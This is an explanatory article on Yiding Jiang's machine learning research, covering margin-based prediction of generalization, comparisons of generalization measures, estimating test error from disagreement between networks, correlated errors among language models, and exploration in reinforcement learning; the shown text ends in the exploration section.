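# Yiding Jiang's research on predicting generalization and on safety pretraining of language models

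## 2018–2020: Measuring which trained networks will generalize

Yiding Jiang is a machine learning researcher who studies generalization, the ability of a trained model to do well on data it has not seen. According to Jiang's homepage, Jiang earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering and computer science at UC Berkeley, working on robotics and generative models under Ken Goldberg, and was then an AI resident at Google Research. Jiang went on to a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University under Zico Kolter, with a Google PhD Fellowship. The thesis, listed in *Ph.D. Dissertations, Carnegie Mellon University*, is "Quantifying, Understanding, and Improving Generalization in Deep Learning" (2025). The abstract of a talk Jiang gave in February of that year, University of Toronto's *The Current and New Frontiers of Generalization* (2025), divides the subject similarly, covering first the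 limits of current theory and new ways to evaluate error, then exploration as a way to improve generalization.

### Training error, test error and the gap between them

A neural network that labels images is a function with many adjustable weights. Training sets those weights, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD takes a small random batch of labelled examples and computes how the network's loss (a score of how wrong its predictions are) would change with each weight. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many thousands of times. The engineer sets other quantities, called hyperparameters, before training, such as the step size (the learning rate), the batch size, and the depth and width of the network.

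A network's training error is the share of training examples it labels wrongly after training, and its test error is the share of new examples it labels wrongly. The difference between the two is the generalization gap. Jiang later studied language models, which learn by the same kind of procedure in two stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict text, and post-training teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

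Statistical learning theory has long tried to bound the gap between training and test error without using new data. The classical approach measures how rich a family of functions is, for instance by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For a linear classifier with p weights that fits n training examples perfectly, the bound on test error is roughly p/n. This works well when examples far outnumber weights, but with ten million weights and 50,000 images the ratio is 200, and an error rate can't exceed 1. Lecturers at the University of Washington teach that bounds for neural networks are rarely below 1 when calculated with real values.

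Generalization bounds have problems beyond their size. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) point out in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that explanations based on VC dimension wrongly predict whether the generalization gap grows or shrinks as a network becomes wider or deeper, and that some newer bounds grow with the amount of training data while the actual gap shrinks. A held-out test set gives a sharp estimate of error but doesn't explain why the network succeeded.

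### Margins at several layers

Jiang's first answer, written during the Google residency, was to predict the gap from distances. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, started from the finding that deep networks can fit randomly labelled data perfectly, so a training loss near zero cannot tell a good network from a bad one. How far the training points lie from the decision boundary, the surface on which two classes tie, might do better. In a linear classifier that distance, the margin, has an exact formula. In a deep network the surface is curved and exact computation is intractable, so the team used a first-order approximation:

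$$d(x^l) = \frac{f_i(x^l) - f_j(x^l)}{\lVert \nabla_{x^l} f_i(x^l) - \nabla_{x^l} f_j(x^l) \rVert_2}$$

Here x^l is the vector of activations that a training image produces at layer l, f_i is the network's score for the true class, and f_j is the highest score among the other classes. The numerator is the true class's lead, and the denominator is the rate at which that lead can shrink as the activations move. If the lead is 6 and can shrink by 2 per unit of movement, the boundary is about 3 units away.

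In a network with ReLU activations, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive constant changes the raw distances at that layer, but the predictions stay the same if the next layer's weights are divided by the same constant. To correct for this, the team computed the variance of each activation across the training set and divided every distance by the square root of the sum of these variances.

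This leaves thousands of normalized distances per layer, with misclassified points already excluded. Five numbers summarize them: the median, the two quartiles, and two "fences" that mark how far the distances spread outside the quartiles. Taking these at the input and at three evenly spaced hidden layers gives 20 numbers for any network, whatever its depth. A linear regression on their logarithms then predicts the generalization gap.

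To fit and test the regression, Jiang and colleagues trained 756 networks and released them as a dataset called DEMOGEN. To Jiang's knowledge, it was the first collection of models made for studying generalization. It contains 216 nine-layer convolutional networks and 216 residual networks (32 layers deep, with connections that skip layers), all trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The other 324 are residual networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Within each group, the networks differ in width, normalization, regularization and whether training used altered copies of the images. Some of the convolutional networks were trained on data with 20% of the labels corrupted.

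The regression fit the data closely, with an adjusted R² (the share of variation in the gap that it accounts for, after a penalty for the number of inputs) of 0.94 for the convolutional networks, 0.87 for the residual networks on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for those on CIFAR-100. On networks that were not used to fit it, R² was 0.90, 0.81 and 0.96. The best earlier method, a 2017 bound by Peter Bartlett and colleagues that uses margins only at the output layer, reached 0.72 on the convolutional networks. The regression's advantage could come partly from having 20 inputs where the bound had five, but the best four of the 20 still reached 0.89. Hidden layers mattered most for the residual networks on CIFAR-10, where the best single layer reached only 0.44. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is a little unfair to Bartlett's bound, which is meant to give a provable upper limit rather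 than a close estimate.

### Forty measures on the same networks

A regression must be fitted to a pool of networks whose generalization gaps are already known, so its coefficients may reflect that pool. Jiang's next large study, *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019), noted that the margin experiments had not varied depth, that some of their measures contained parameters learned from the pool, and that the networks differed widely in training error, which could create correlations by itself. It used tighter controls to compare 40 generalization measures, each a number computed from a single trained network.

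The team chose seven hyperparameters (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimizer, weight decay and width), gave each three values, and trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. They repeated the experiment five times and also ran it on a second dataset of house-number digits, which brought the total above 10,000 networks. Each network trained until its loss reached 0.01. With a fixed number of steps, networks that learned faster would have ended with a lower loss, and the loss alone would have predicted the generalization gap.

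The basic score is Kendall's rank correlation, τ. A pair of networks counts as +1 if the one with the higher value of the measure also has the larger generalization gap and −1 if it doesn't, and τ is the average over all pairs. In these experiments, a measure that tracked only a network's depth and was otherwise random would reach τ = 0.362, because depth strongly affects the gap, but it would be useless for comparing two networks of equal depth. Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed τ within small groups of networks that differ in only one hyperparameter, averaged it over all groups for that hyperparameter, and then averaged the results over the seven hyperparameters. The depth-only measure scores 0.11 on this second score, which they call Ψ.

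Varying one thing at a time still leaves open whether the measure has any link to the gap of its own, or whether the hyperparameter drives both. For this the team borrowed a test from causal inference. Let V_μ record which of two networks has the higher measure and V_g which has the larger gap. The score is

$$\mathcal{K}(\mu) = \min_{|S| \le 2} \frac{I(V_\mu ; V_g \mid U_S)}{H(V_g \mid U_S)}$$

where U_S stands for the known values of up to two hyperparameters. The numerator is the information that the measure still carries about the gap once those values are known, and the denominator is the uncertainty that was there to remove. Taking the minimum means that a measure scores near zero if any one or two hyperparameters account for its success.

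| Measure | τ | Ψ | 𝒦 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | −0.251 | −0.154 | 0.000 |
| Spectral bound (from the largest singular values of the layers) | −0.537 | −0.434 | 0.036 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | −0.263 | −0.341 | 0.013 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.024 |
| PAC-Bayes bound (random changes to the weights) | 0.293 | 0.360 | 0.023 |
| Sharpness, scaled to the size of each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.054 |
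| Variance of the gradient at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 | 0.033 |
| True gap plus noise of 0.02, for comparison | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.164 |

Sharpness performed best. It measures how far the weights can be moved in the most damaging direction before training error rises to 10%; a network that tolerates only small changes is in a "sharp" minimum. When the changes were scaled to the size of each weight, the measure correlated positively with the generalization gap along all seven hyperparameters. It scored higher on Ψ than a benchmark made by adding a little noise to the true gap, but well below that benchmark on the other two scores.

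Norms, which measure the size of the weights in various ways, predicted generalization poorly as a group, with the exception of the path norm, which adds up contributions along the routes through the network. The spectral bound correlated negatively with the generalization gap along every hyperparameter, most of all depth, although theory treats a large norm as a sign of excess capacity. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is part of the explanation, because more dropout usually narrows the gap and in these experiments it also went with larger norms. The spectral bound still had a respectable 𝒦 because that score is based on mutual information, which ignores the direction of a relationship and so can rate a reliably wrong measure highly. Jiang and colleagues called their method only a small step towards causal evidence and acknowledged that they had tested only seven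 hyperparameters, fairly small convolutional networks and two image datasets.

### What an average can hide

In October 2020, Dziugaite and colleagues criticized Ψ for being an average. They argued that a theory of generalization should be judged by its weakest prediction. If a measure ranks networks correctly for most changes but reliably gets one kind of change backwards, the average hides the failure a theorist could learn from.

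They kept the ranking task but summarized each measure's results by its worst "environment", a pair of settings that differ in one hyperparameter, such as a depth of two against a depth of three. Within each environment, they trained ten networks per setting from different random seeds and computed how often a measure predicted the wrong direction of change in generalization. Across 24 measures and about 1.6 million comparisons, every measure had at least one environment in which it was wrong every time.

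One bad environment among thousands is enough to produce that verdict, so the breakdown by hyperparameter is more useful. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of changing the training set size, though some norm-based bounds grew with more data in shallow, narrow networks. Many measures failed to predict the effect of changing depth in most environments. When width changed, most differences in the generalization gap were noise, and only 328 of 4,000 environments showed a difference large enough to predict. Jiang's protocol had not filtered out such noise, so some of its scores for width may reflect chance.

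The two studies are not directly comparable, since most of Jiang's networks used dropout and Dziugaite's did not. Both found that the path norm and the flatness measures derived from PAC-Bayes theory predict generalization well on average and that spectral measures predict it poorly. Several measures in Jiang's study predict how depth affects generalization on CIFAR-10, but none in Dziugaite's does much better than chance. It seems safest to treat the 2019 ranking as a result about the one population of networks it was based on.

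### The NeurIPS 2020 competition

Such a study requires training thousands of networks, which few academic groups can afford. Jiang led the organizers, from Google and several universities and companies, who turned the protocol into a public contest at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Dziugaite and her co-author Daniel Roy were also organizers.

Entrants submitted code that takes a trained network and its training data and returns one number, which should be larger when the generalization gap is larger (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, 2020). The organizers ran the code on their own servers, without internet access, on networks that the entrants never saw. Two public tasks were for debugging. Two hidden tasks set the leaderboard scores during the development phase, which opened on 14 July 2020, and four more decided the result after the final phase began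 on 22 October (CodaLab, *Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, 2020). The final four used photographs of flowers, pets and clothing as well as CIFAR-10, and two families of convolutional network. Nearly all the networks fitted their training data almost perfectly, but two with the same architecture could differ by as much as 20 percentage points in test accuracy.

The score was the conditional mutual information from the 2019 study, taking the minimum over sets of known hyperparameters within each task and then averaging across tasks. According to one participant's forum post, *explain the baseline behavior*, the sharpness baseline scored 0.104 on one public task and 0.005 on the other. The scoring program reported the average as 5.46, on a scale where a perfect measure would score 100. One entrant had 6.51 on the final leaderboard, a figure that Jiang confirmed (Vashisht, 2020, *Final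 leaderboard does not pick my best submission out of the 3*).

Parth Natekar and Manik Sharma, of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, won the competition. The winners' report, Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, looks at what networks do with data and leaves the size of their weights aside. The winning solution rests on two ideas:

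- **Consistency.** The Davies–Bouldin index compares how widely the activations of each class scatter with how far apart the classes lie. Because it is a ratio, it allows comparison between networks of different shapes.
- **Robustness.** Blend two training images of the same class, feed the blend to the network and count the errors. Blending keeps the altered image close to data that the network knows, and it needs no expertise about the dataset. It also exposes memorized labels, because a blend that includes a mislabelled image tends to come out wrong.

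Natekar and Sharma also tried Jiang's margins, with the same normalization, but measured them on altered training data. They replaced the fitted regression with a simple summary of the margin distribution, so they did not need a pool of networks with known generalization gaps.

The other two leading teams used related methods, one testing robustness to altered images and the other tracking how labels vary among neighbouring points in a network's internal representations. None of these methods amounts to a theory; checking a network on blended training images, for example, is closer to making a substitute test set. The organizers did not claim otherwise. *Methods and Analysis of The First Competition in Predicting Generalization* (Jiang, Natekar and colleagues, 2021), written jointly with the three leading teams, discusses solutions and common failure modes, and still concludes that conventional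 statistical learning falls short of explaining why deep learning works.

### Fragile measures

A later criticism is that the measures' values can change greatly when test error barely does. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, changed one training setting at a time, in ways that barely affected test error, and tracked each measure. They began with the path norm, the one norm that had done well in 2019. For a 50-layer residual network trained on images of clothing by SGD with momentum, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. Switching to Adam, another common optimizer, at the same learning rate lowered it to around 0.1, and it no longer moved in one direction. Cutting Adam's learning rate tenfold raised it above 100,000 again. The 2019 results hinted at this sensitivity, since the path norm's correlation with the gap was only 0.049 when learning rate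 alone varied.

The measure can also keep changing after learning has practically finished. With Adam at the higher learning rate, the path norm kept rising after the network had fitted every training example, while test error stayed on a comparable scale. Zhang and Louis prove that in networks whose normalization layers cancel the scale of the weights, a suitable training schedule can make the weights arbitrarily large and leave every prediction identical at every step. Any measure that depends on raw weight size will then become very large for reasons unrelated to generalization.

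PAC-Bayes measures were more stable when the optimizer changed, but one of the best regarded gave nearly the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, although CIFAR-10 is much harder to learn. Stability also doesn't make a measure useful on its own, since parameter count is perfectly stable but correlated negatively with the generalization gap in Jiang's study.

The choice of optimizer can change how well a network generalizes, and Zhang and Louis accept that a measure should respond to the optimizer when the network's predictions change. They object to measures that swing widely while test error and predictions stay essentially fixed. They want anyone who proposes a measure to report how it behaves under changes of optimizer and learning rate, whether it ranks datasets by difficulty, and whether it settles once training error reaches zero.

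Their own preferred benchmark measures how likely a network with random weights is to fit the training data. It tracked the difficulty of datasets well, but it cannot reflect the effect of the optimizer, and it relies on an approximation that leaves out how networks learn features. They recommend it mainly as a pointer towards measures of the function a network computes, rather than of its weights. Jiang had already moved in that direction by estimating test error from how often two trained networks disagree. Rescaling the weights does not change this quantity as long as the predictions stay the same.

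## 2021–2024: Estimating error from disagreement between networks

Two networks of the same design that each mislabel 10% of new images can disagree on anywhere from 0% of the images, if they make identical mistakes, to 20%, if their mistakes fall on different images. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, found that the disagreement rate tends to be close to the test error, which is 10% in this example. They trained pairs of classifiers on separate random parts of a dataset until each fitted its own part perfectly, then compared their predictions on test data. The match held approximately for residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for kernel methods, and for decision trees on 92 small classification tasks. It held even for classifiers with high error.

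Counting disagreements requires no labels, so the match between disagreement rate and test error suggests a way to estimate test error from unlabelled data. Unlike most measures computed from a network's weights and training data, the disagreement rate estimates the error directly, and computing it requires only the networks' predictions.

### Two runs on the same data

Training two networks on separate datasets requires either labeling twice as much data or giving each network only half of it. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) instead trained both networks on the same data and changed only the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the examples. One would expect two such networks to agree on almost every input, which would make their disagreement useless as an estimate of error.

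They disagreed nearly as often as before. The table gives averages over 100 residual networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| What differs between the two runs | Test error | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and starting weights | 0.336 | 0.348 |
| Training data only | 0.341 | 0.354 |
| Starting weights only | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| Order of the examples only | 0.335 | 0.302 |

When two networks are trained on the same data, their disagreement understates the error by about a tenth. In the wider experiments, which varied width, depth and batch size on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of house-number digits, test error for such pairs was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement rate. The two were highly correlated, with R² generally above 0.85. Some of that correlation came from combining networks trained with and without altered copies of the images, because the two groups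 have quite different error rates. Within either group, R² was closer to 0.7 and Kendall's τ was about 0.6, so disagreement still tracked small differences between similar networks, but less accurately.

### Why calibration implies the equality

Disagreement and error match only on average, and they differ on many individual images. Nakkiran and Bansal found this when they tested and rejected an obvious explanation for the match, that every network gets the easy images right and guesses at random on the hard ones. On a hard image, a second network's guess would then match the first network's as often as the true label does, so disagreement would equal error on every image.

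Jiang and colleagues attributed the match between disagreement and test error to calibration. Training the same network many times produces an ensemble, whose confidence in a class for a given image is the share of runs that predict that class. The ensemble is calibrated if, among images for which its confidence in a class is q, a fraction q belong to that class.

The proof for two classes is short. Consider only the images for which a share q of runs predict class 0, and so a share 1 − q predict class 1. Two independent runs disagree if one picks class 0 and the other class 1, in either order:

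$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$$

Calibration implies that a fraction q of these images belong to class 0, and a single run misclassifies each of those with probability 1 − q. The remaining fraction 1 − q belong to class 1, and the run misclassifies each of those with probability q. Its expected error is therefore also q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q. Since the two rates match at every level of confidence, the expected disagreement rate over the whole dataset equals the expected test error. Jiang and colleagues named this the Generalization Disagreement Equality (GDE).

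With a confidence of 0.8, the error and the disagreement rate both come to 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. They are equal on average over this group of images, but not on each image. The disagreement rate is 32% on every image, while runs err 20% of the time on the images that belong to class 0 and 80% of the time on those that belong to class 1. Because 80% of the images belong to class 0, the average error is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. A typical single run also has this error, but a majority vote of all the runs would err on only 20% of these images.

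With more than two classes, a weaker condition is enough, in which calibration holds after pooling the classes. Real ensembles satisfy it only approximately, so the team defined a class-aggregated calibration error (CACE):

$$\text{CACE} = \int_0^1 \Big| \sum_k p\big(Y=k,\ \tilde h_k(X)=q\big) - q \sum_k p\big(\tilde h_k(X)=q\big) \Big| \, dq$$

Here Y is the true class of image X, and h̃_k(X) is the share of runs that assign it class k. For each confidence q, the formula covers every pair of an image and a class that received a share q of the votes, and compares the number of correct pairs with the number expected if a fraction q were correct. The expected disagreement rate and the expected test error differ by at most CACE. For CIFAR-10 runs that differed in both data and starting weights, CACE was 0.044 and the actual gap was 0.012. For runs that differed only in data order, CACE was 0.101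 and the gap was 0.033. The bound is three to four times the actual gap, but it ranks the settings roughly correctly.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge several gaps. They do not explain why ensembles of networks trained by SGD should be calibrated. Their theorem concerns an average over many runs, so it does not explain why one pair of networks is usually enough in practice, even though an ensemble of two is badly calibrated (its CACE is above 0.42). Anyone who cannot assume calibration also needs labelled test data to check it, which the method is meant to avoid.

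### The objection from circularity

Kirsch and Gal (2022) report in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that the team added this last caveat to the final version after reading a draft of the note. Kirsch and Gal argue that the bound is informative only if CACE is known on the data in question, but that computing CACE requires the labels the method was supposed to replace, and with those labels one can measure the error directly.

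Measuring calibration once and assuming that it carries over to new data would avoid this problem. Kirsch and Gal tested this assumption with 25 wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. They sorted test images by how much the networks disagreed and measured the calibration error as they included images with more disagreement. The error rose even on ordinary CIFAR-10 test data, and was higher throughout on CINIC-10, which adds images from another source. They found the same pattern on ImageNet and on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Calibration is therefore worst where the networks disagree most, which is where a warning of high error would be most useful.

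Kirsch and Gal also rewrote the proof in a few lines. The original's "expected disagreement" is the ensemble's prediction of its own error, and calibration at every level of confidence is such a strong condition that it almost immediately implies that this prediction equals the true error. The theorem therefore looks more like a restatement than an explanation. But the empirical finding held in their experiments. Test error kept rising almost linearly with disagreement as calibration got worse, so something other than the calibration bound must explain the relationship.

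### An explanation from features

Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, looked for an explanation that does not assume calibration. They trained 20 residual networks on CIFAR-10 and extracted 50 principal components (the main directions of variation) from the last hidden layer of each. They treated strongly correlated components in different networks as the same feature, which left 680 features, and recorded which networks had learned each feature and which images contained it.

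A few features were very common and most were rare. The more images contained a feature, the more networks had learned it. Networks made their most confident predictions on images with few features, contrary to an earlier theory in which an image with many features is easy to classify. Networks that shared many features also tended to make the same mistakes.

Jiang, Baek and Kolter built a simplified model from these observations. In it, some images contain a few "dominant" features and others contain many rare ones. Each network can learn only a limited number of features, and learns them in proportion to how common they are. It classifies an image correctly if it has learned at least one of the image's features, and otherwise guesses. They derived formulas for accuracy and agreement from these rules. At the starting values used in their simulations, the formulas give an accuracy of about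 84% and an agreement of about 88%. The two are therefore approximately equal, with agreement slightly higher, as in real networks trained on shared data. The approximate equality holds when network capacity changes, but fails if rare features become more numerous while dominant ones do not. The model replaces the assumption of calibration with an assumption about how features are distributed.

This implies that merging CIFAR-10's ten classes into two, three or five larger ones should preserve the equality, and the gap between agreement and accuracy did stay at 0.04 to 0.05. Splitting the images into five groups by how blue they are should disturb the equality, because that changes the mix of features. The gap rose to between 0.07 and 0.10 in three of the groups and stayed at 0.05 in the other two. These larger gaps are weaker support than they seem, because each group is only a fifth of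 the dataset and networks made far more errors on it. Relative to the error rate, the largest gap (0.10 with an error of 0.41) is about the same as the gap on the full dataset (0.05 with an error of 0.19).

### Agreement on the line

These results concern new data from the same source as the training data. Nakkiran and Bansal had warned that the match between disagreement and error degrades on out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Jiang's 2021 experiments were more encouraging, at least for networks first trained on ImageNet and then on one of the four PACS styles. Disagreement still approximately matched error for most pairs of styles. It failed to match from photographs to cartoons or sketches and from sketches to photographs, and nobody could tell in advance which pairs would fail without labels from the new style.

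Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a more dependable relationship by comparing agreement on the two kinds of data. They built on a finding by John Miller and colleagues that if one plots many models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data, the points often fall on a straight line. Baek and colleagues plotted the agreement between pairs of networks in the same way and got a second line with almost the same slope and intercept:

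$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{ID}}) + b$$
$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_{\text{OOD}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_{\text{ID}}) + b$$

ID stands for in-distribution, meaning data from the original source. Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform, which converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left. For example, it turns 50% into 0 and 90% into 1.28. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where accuracies would otherwise bunch together and bend the line.

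Fitting the second line requires no OOD labels, so one can use its slope and intercept to predict OOD accuracy. Suppose the agreement line has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.3, and a network is 90% accurate on familiar data. Its transformed accuracy is about 1.282, and 0.8 × 1.282 − 0.3 ≈ 0.73. About 77% of the bell curve's area lies to the left of 0.73, so the predicted OOD accuracy is 77%.

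Baek and colleagues call this procedure ALine-S. A refined version, ALine-D, also uses how often the particular network agrees with each of the others on the OOD data. Eliminating b from the two equations gives, for any pair of networks h and h′,

$$\tfrac12\big[\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{OOD}}(h)) + \Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{OOD}}(h'))\big] = \Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_{\text{OOD}}) + a\Big(\tfrac12\big[\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{ID}}(h)) + \Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{ID}}(h'))\big] - \Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_{\text{ID}})\Big)$$

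Every term on the right side can be measured. Each pair of networks gives one equation, and three networks are enough to solve for the unknown accuracies. With more networks, least squares gives the best fit.

The table shows the average error of the accuracy estimates, in percentage points. Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) was the strongest competing method. It uses labelled data to find a confidence threshold below which the share of predictions equals the error rate, then estimates the error on new data as the share of predictions below that threshold. "Plain agreement" uses the agreement rate on the OOD data as the accuracy estimate, as GDE would suggest.

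| Shift | ALine-D | ATC | Plain agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (a re-collected CIFAR-10 test set) | 1.11 | 1.21 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (another re-collection) | 3.93 | 4.35 | 5.42 |
| ImageNetV2 (a re-collected ImageNet test set) | 2.06 | 1.14 | 6.70 |
| fMoW (satellite images) | 1.30 | 1.53 | 8.99 |
| Camelyon17 (cancer tissue) | 5.47 | 11.93 | 6.79 |
| iWildCam (wildlife camera traps) | 4.95 | 12.12 | 7.35 |

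ALine-D's lead over ATC was small on the first four shifts, and ATC did better on ImageNetV2. ATC did badly on networks with low OOD accuracy, while ALine-D did about equally well on strong and weak networks. The claim that estimates are accurate to within 2 points where the linear relationship holds is slightly overstated, given the result on CIFAR-10.2. Among the shifts in the main set with a strong correlation, CIFAR-10.2 was also the only one where the two slopes differed by a statistically significant amount.

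On Camelyon17 and iWildCam, a straight line fits both accuracy and agreement poorly. Networks with the same accuracy on familiar tissue images varied widely in accuracy on new ones, and a line explained only 26% of the variation. A line fit agreement about as poorly, explaining 23%. The method's main practical advantage is that users can see a poor fit in agreement without labels, and so know to distrust the accuracy estimate. ATC has no such check. The link between the two fits is an observed regularity, though, and no theorem rules out a shift where agreement follows a line and accuracy doesn't.

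The matching slopes seemed specific to neural networks. For random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and other older methods, agreement often followed a straight line, but a different one from accuracy. The networks could have different architectures. They could also be snapshots of one network taken during training, which gave estimates with an average error of 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1.

### Fine-tuned foundation models

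Those networks were mostly trained from scratch and had plenty of opportunity to diverge. Engineers now more often start from a foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data, and train it briefly on their task. Copies that start from the same weights may make nearly the same mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024), by a Carnegie Mellon team that again included Baek and Kolter, tested whether agreement-on-the-line still holds for such copies.

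Whether the agreement line matched the accuracy line depended on the source of randomness. If the copies differed only in the order of the examples or in which tenth of the data they saw, they agreed almost as often on OOD data as on familiar data, and the agreement line suggested that accuracy would hardly fall. Giving each copy a randomly initialized final layer brought the two lines together. For the image model CLIP, tested on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, this cut the average prediction error from about 36% of the true accuracy to 15%. In the CIFAR-10 experiments above, by contrast, using different training data came closest to the equality. A linear classifier on top of CLIP's fixed features also behaved this way, which weakens the idea that only neural networks do.

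Mixing base models also worked for language. Versions of GPT-2, OPT and Llama, trained on different collections of text and then fine-tuned on the same task, fell on one line. On questions about Reddit posts, ALine-D's error was 3.6%, compared with 19.1% for ATC, though ATC was again better on ImageNetV2, at 3.0% compared with 8.4%. The method failed on pretrained models used without fine-tuning, as many people now use language models.

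### Language models that make the same mistakes

Correlated errors are not by themselves fatal to GDE, which in fact depends on them. Suppose two models each have error e, both get a share w of the questions wrong, and on a fraction s of those they give the same wrong answer. They disagree if exactly one is wrong, or if both are wrong in different ways, so their disagreement rate is

$$2(e-w) + w(1-s) = 2e - w(1+s)$$

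Disagreement equals the models' error rate e only if w(1 + s) = e, where w is the share of questions both models get wrong and s is the share of those on which they give the same wrong answer. With e = 30% and s = 0.6, w must be about 19%. If w is 25%, disagreement falls to 20% and underestimates the error by a third.

For large language models, s is high. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company or with the same architecture. They also overlapped more between more accurate models,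 even after the team accounted for those links. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, both got about 22% of the test wrong and gave the same answer to 99.9% of those questions, so disagreement between them would reveal almost none of these errors.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. On a test of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. These figures partly reflect the questions, because models with little else in common will pick the same tempting wrong option. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares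 how often each pair of models gives the same wrong answers with how often other models give those answers. This helps in deciding whether two models share a flaw, but a shared mistake lowers disagreement whatever its cause.

Many applications sample a single model's answer several times and trust an answer that recurs. The calibration theorem also applies here, since two answers sampled from a calibrated model disagree as often as the model errs. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested this practice with 265,000 samples on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics, gathered by 53 people in a computer science course. Agreement among 50 samples only weakly predicted whether the majority answer was right, with rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.59.

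OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in 2025, did worst on the science questions. On average, 89% of its samples gave the majority answer, so two random samples would disagree at most about a fifth of the time. Yet the majority answer was wrong 52% of the time, and still wrong 48% of the time when at least 80% of samples agreed. GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step, was wrong in 28% of such cases. These models are old by late 2026, but a smaller check on Claude models as recent as Opus 4.7 showed the same overconfidence. The two smaller Claude models also gave the same wrong answers as GPT models more often than chance would explain.

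## 2023–2026: Improving generalization through exploration and the choice of training data

Margins and disagreement rates apply to trained networks. From 2023, Jiang worked on an earlier step, the choice of training data, starting with reinforcement learning, where the learner gathers its own data.

A reinforcement learning agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and collects rewards. At each step it observes the current state and chooses an action using its policy, a rule that maps states to actions. Many algorithms derive the policy from Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy. If the agent always took the action with the highest estimated Q-value, it might never find out whether a rarely tried action is better, so it also has to explore.

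Generalization here means doing well in new environments from the same family, such as game levels the agent has never played. Researchers had mostly treated this as a problem of overfitting and borrowed remedies from image classification, such as dropout and training on altered copies of the images. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) argued in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that these remedies leave out exploration. An agent learns nothing about the parts of a level it never visits, even if its network resists overfitting.

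### Exploring more than the training levels require

Their simplest demonstration uses no neural network, so overfitting by a network can't explain the result. An agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid, losing 0.04 for each step and gaining 2 for reaching a goal in one corner. During training it always starts in a neighbouring corner, four steps away along one edge. At test time it starts in the corner diagonally opposite the goal. The best training route follows a single edge, so an agent can master it while learning almost nothing about the rest of the grid.

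The team compared two ways of exploring. The ε-greedy rule takes a random action with a fixed probability ε and otherwise takes the action that looks best. The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule adds a bonus for actions that the agent has rarely tried:

$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \Big[ Q(s,a') + c\sqrt{\log t \,/\, N(s,a')} \Big]$$

Here s is the current state, t counts the steps so far, N(s, a′) counts how often the agent has already tried a′ there, and c sets the size of the bonus. Over 100 trials of 1,000 episodes each, both agents quickly learned the best training route. From the test corner, the UCB agent reliably took the best route, while the ε-greedy agent did worse and its results varied widely from trial to trial.

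Counting visits doesn't work in a video game, where the agent rarely sees exactly the same screen twice. For these games the team built Exploration via Distributional Ensemble (EDE), which measures uncertainty by how much several predictors disagree. Jiang's earlier error estimates had also relied on disagreement. Uncertainty can be epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more data, or aleatoric, meaning that it comes from randomness and remains however much data the agent gathers. Training on many levels adds aleatoric uncertainty, because the same screen can lead to different rewards in different levels and the agent cannot tell which level it is in. An agent that sought out both kinds of uncertainty would keep returning to such screens and learn little.

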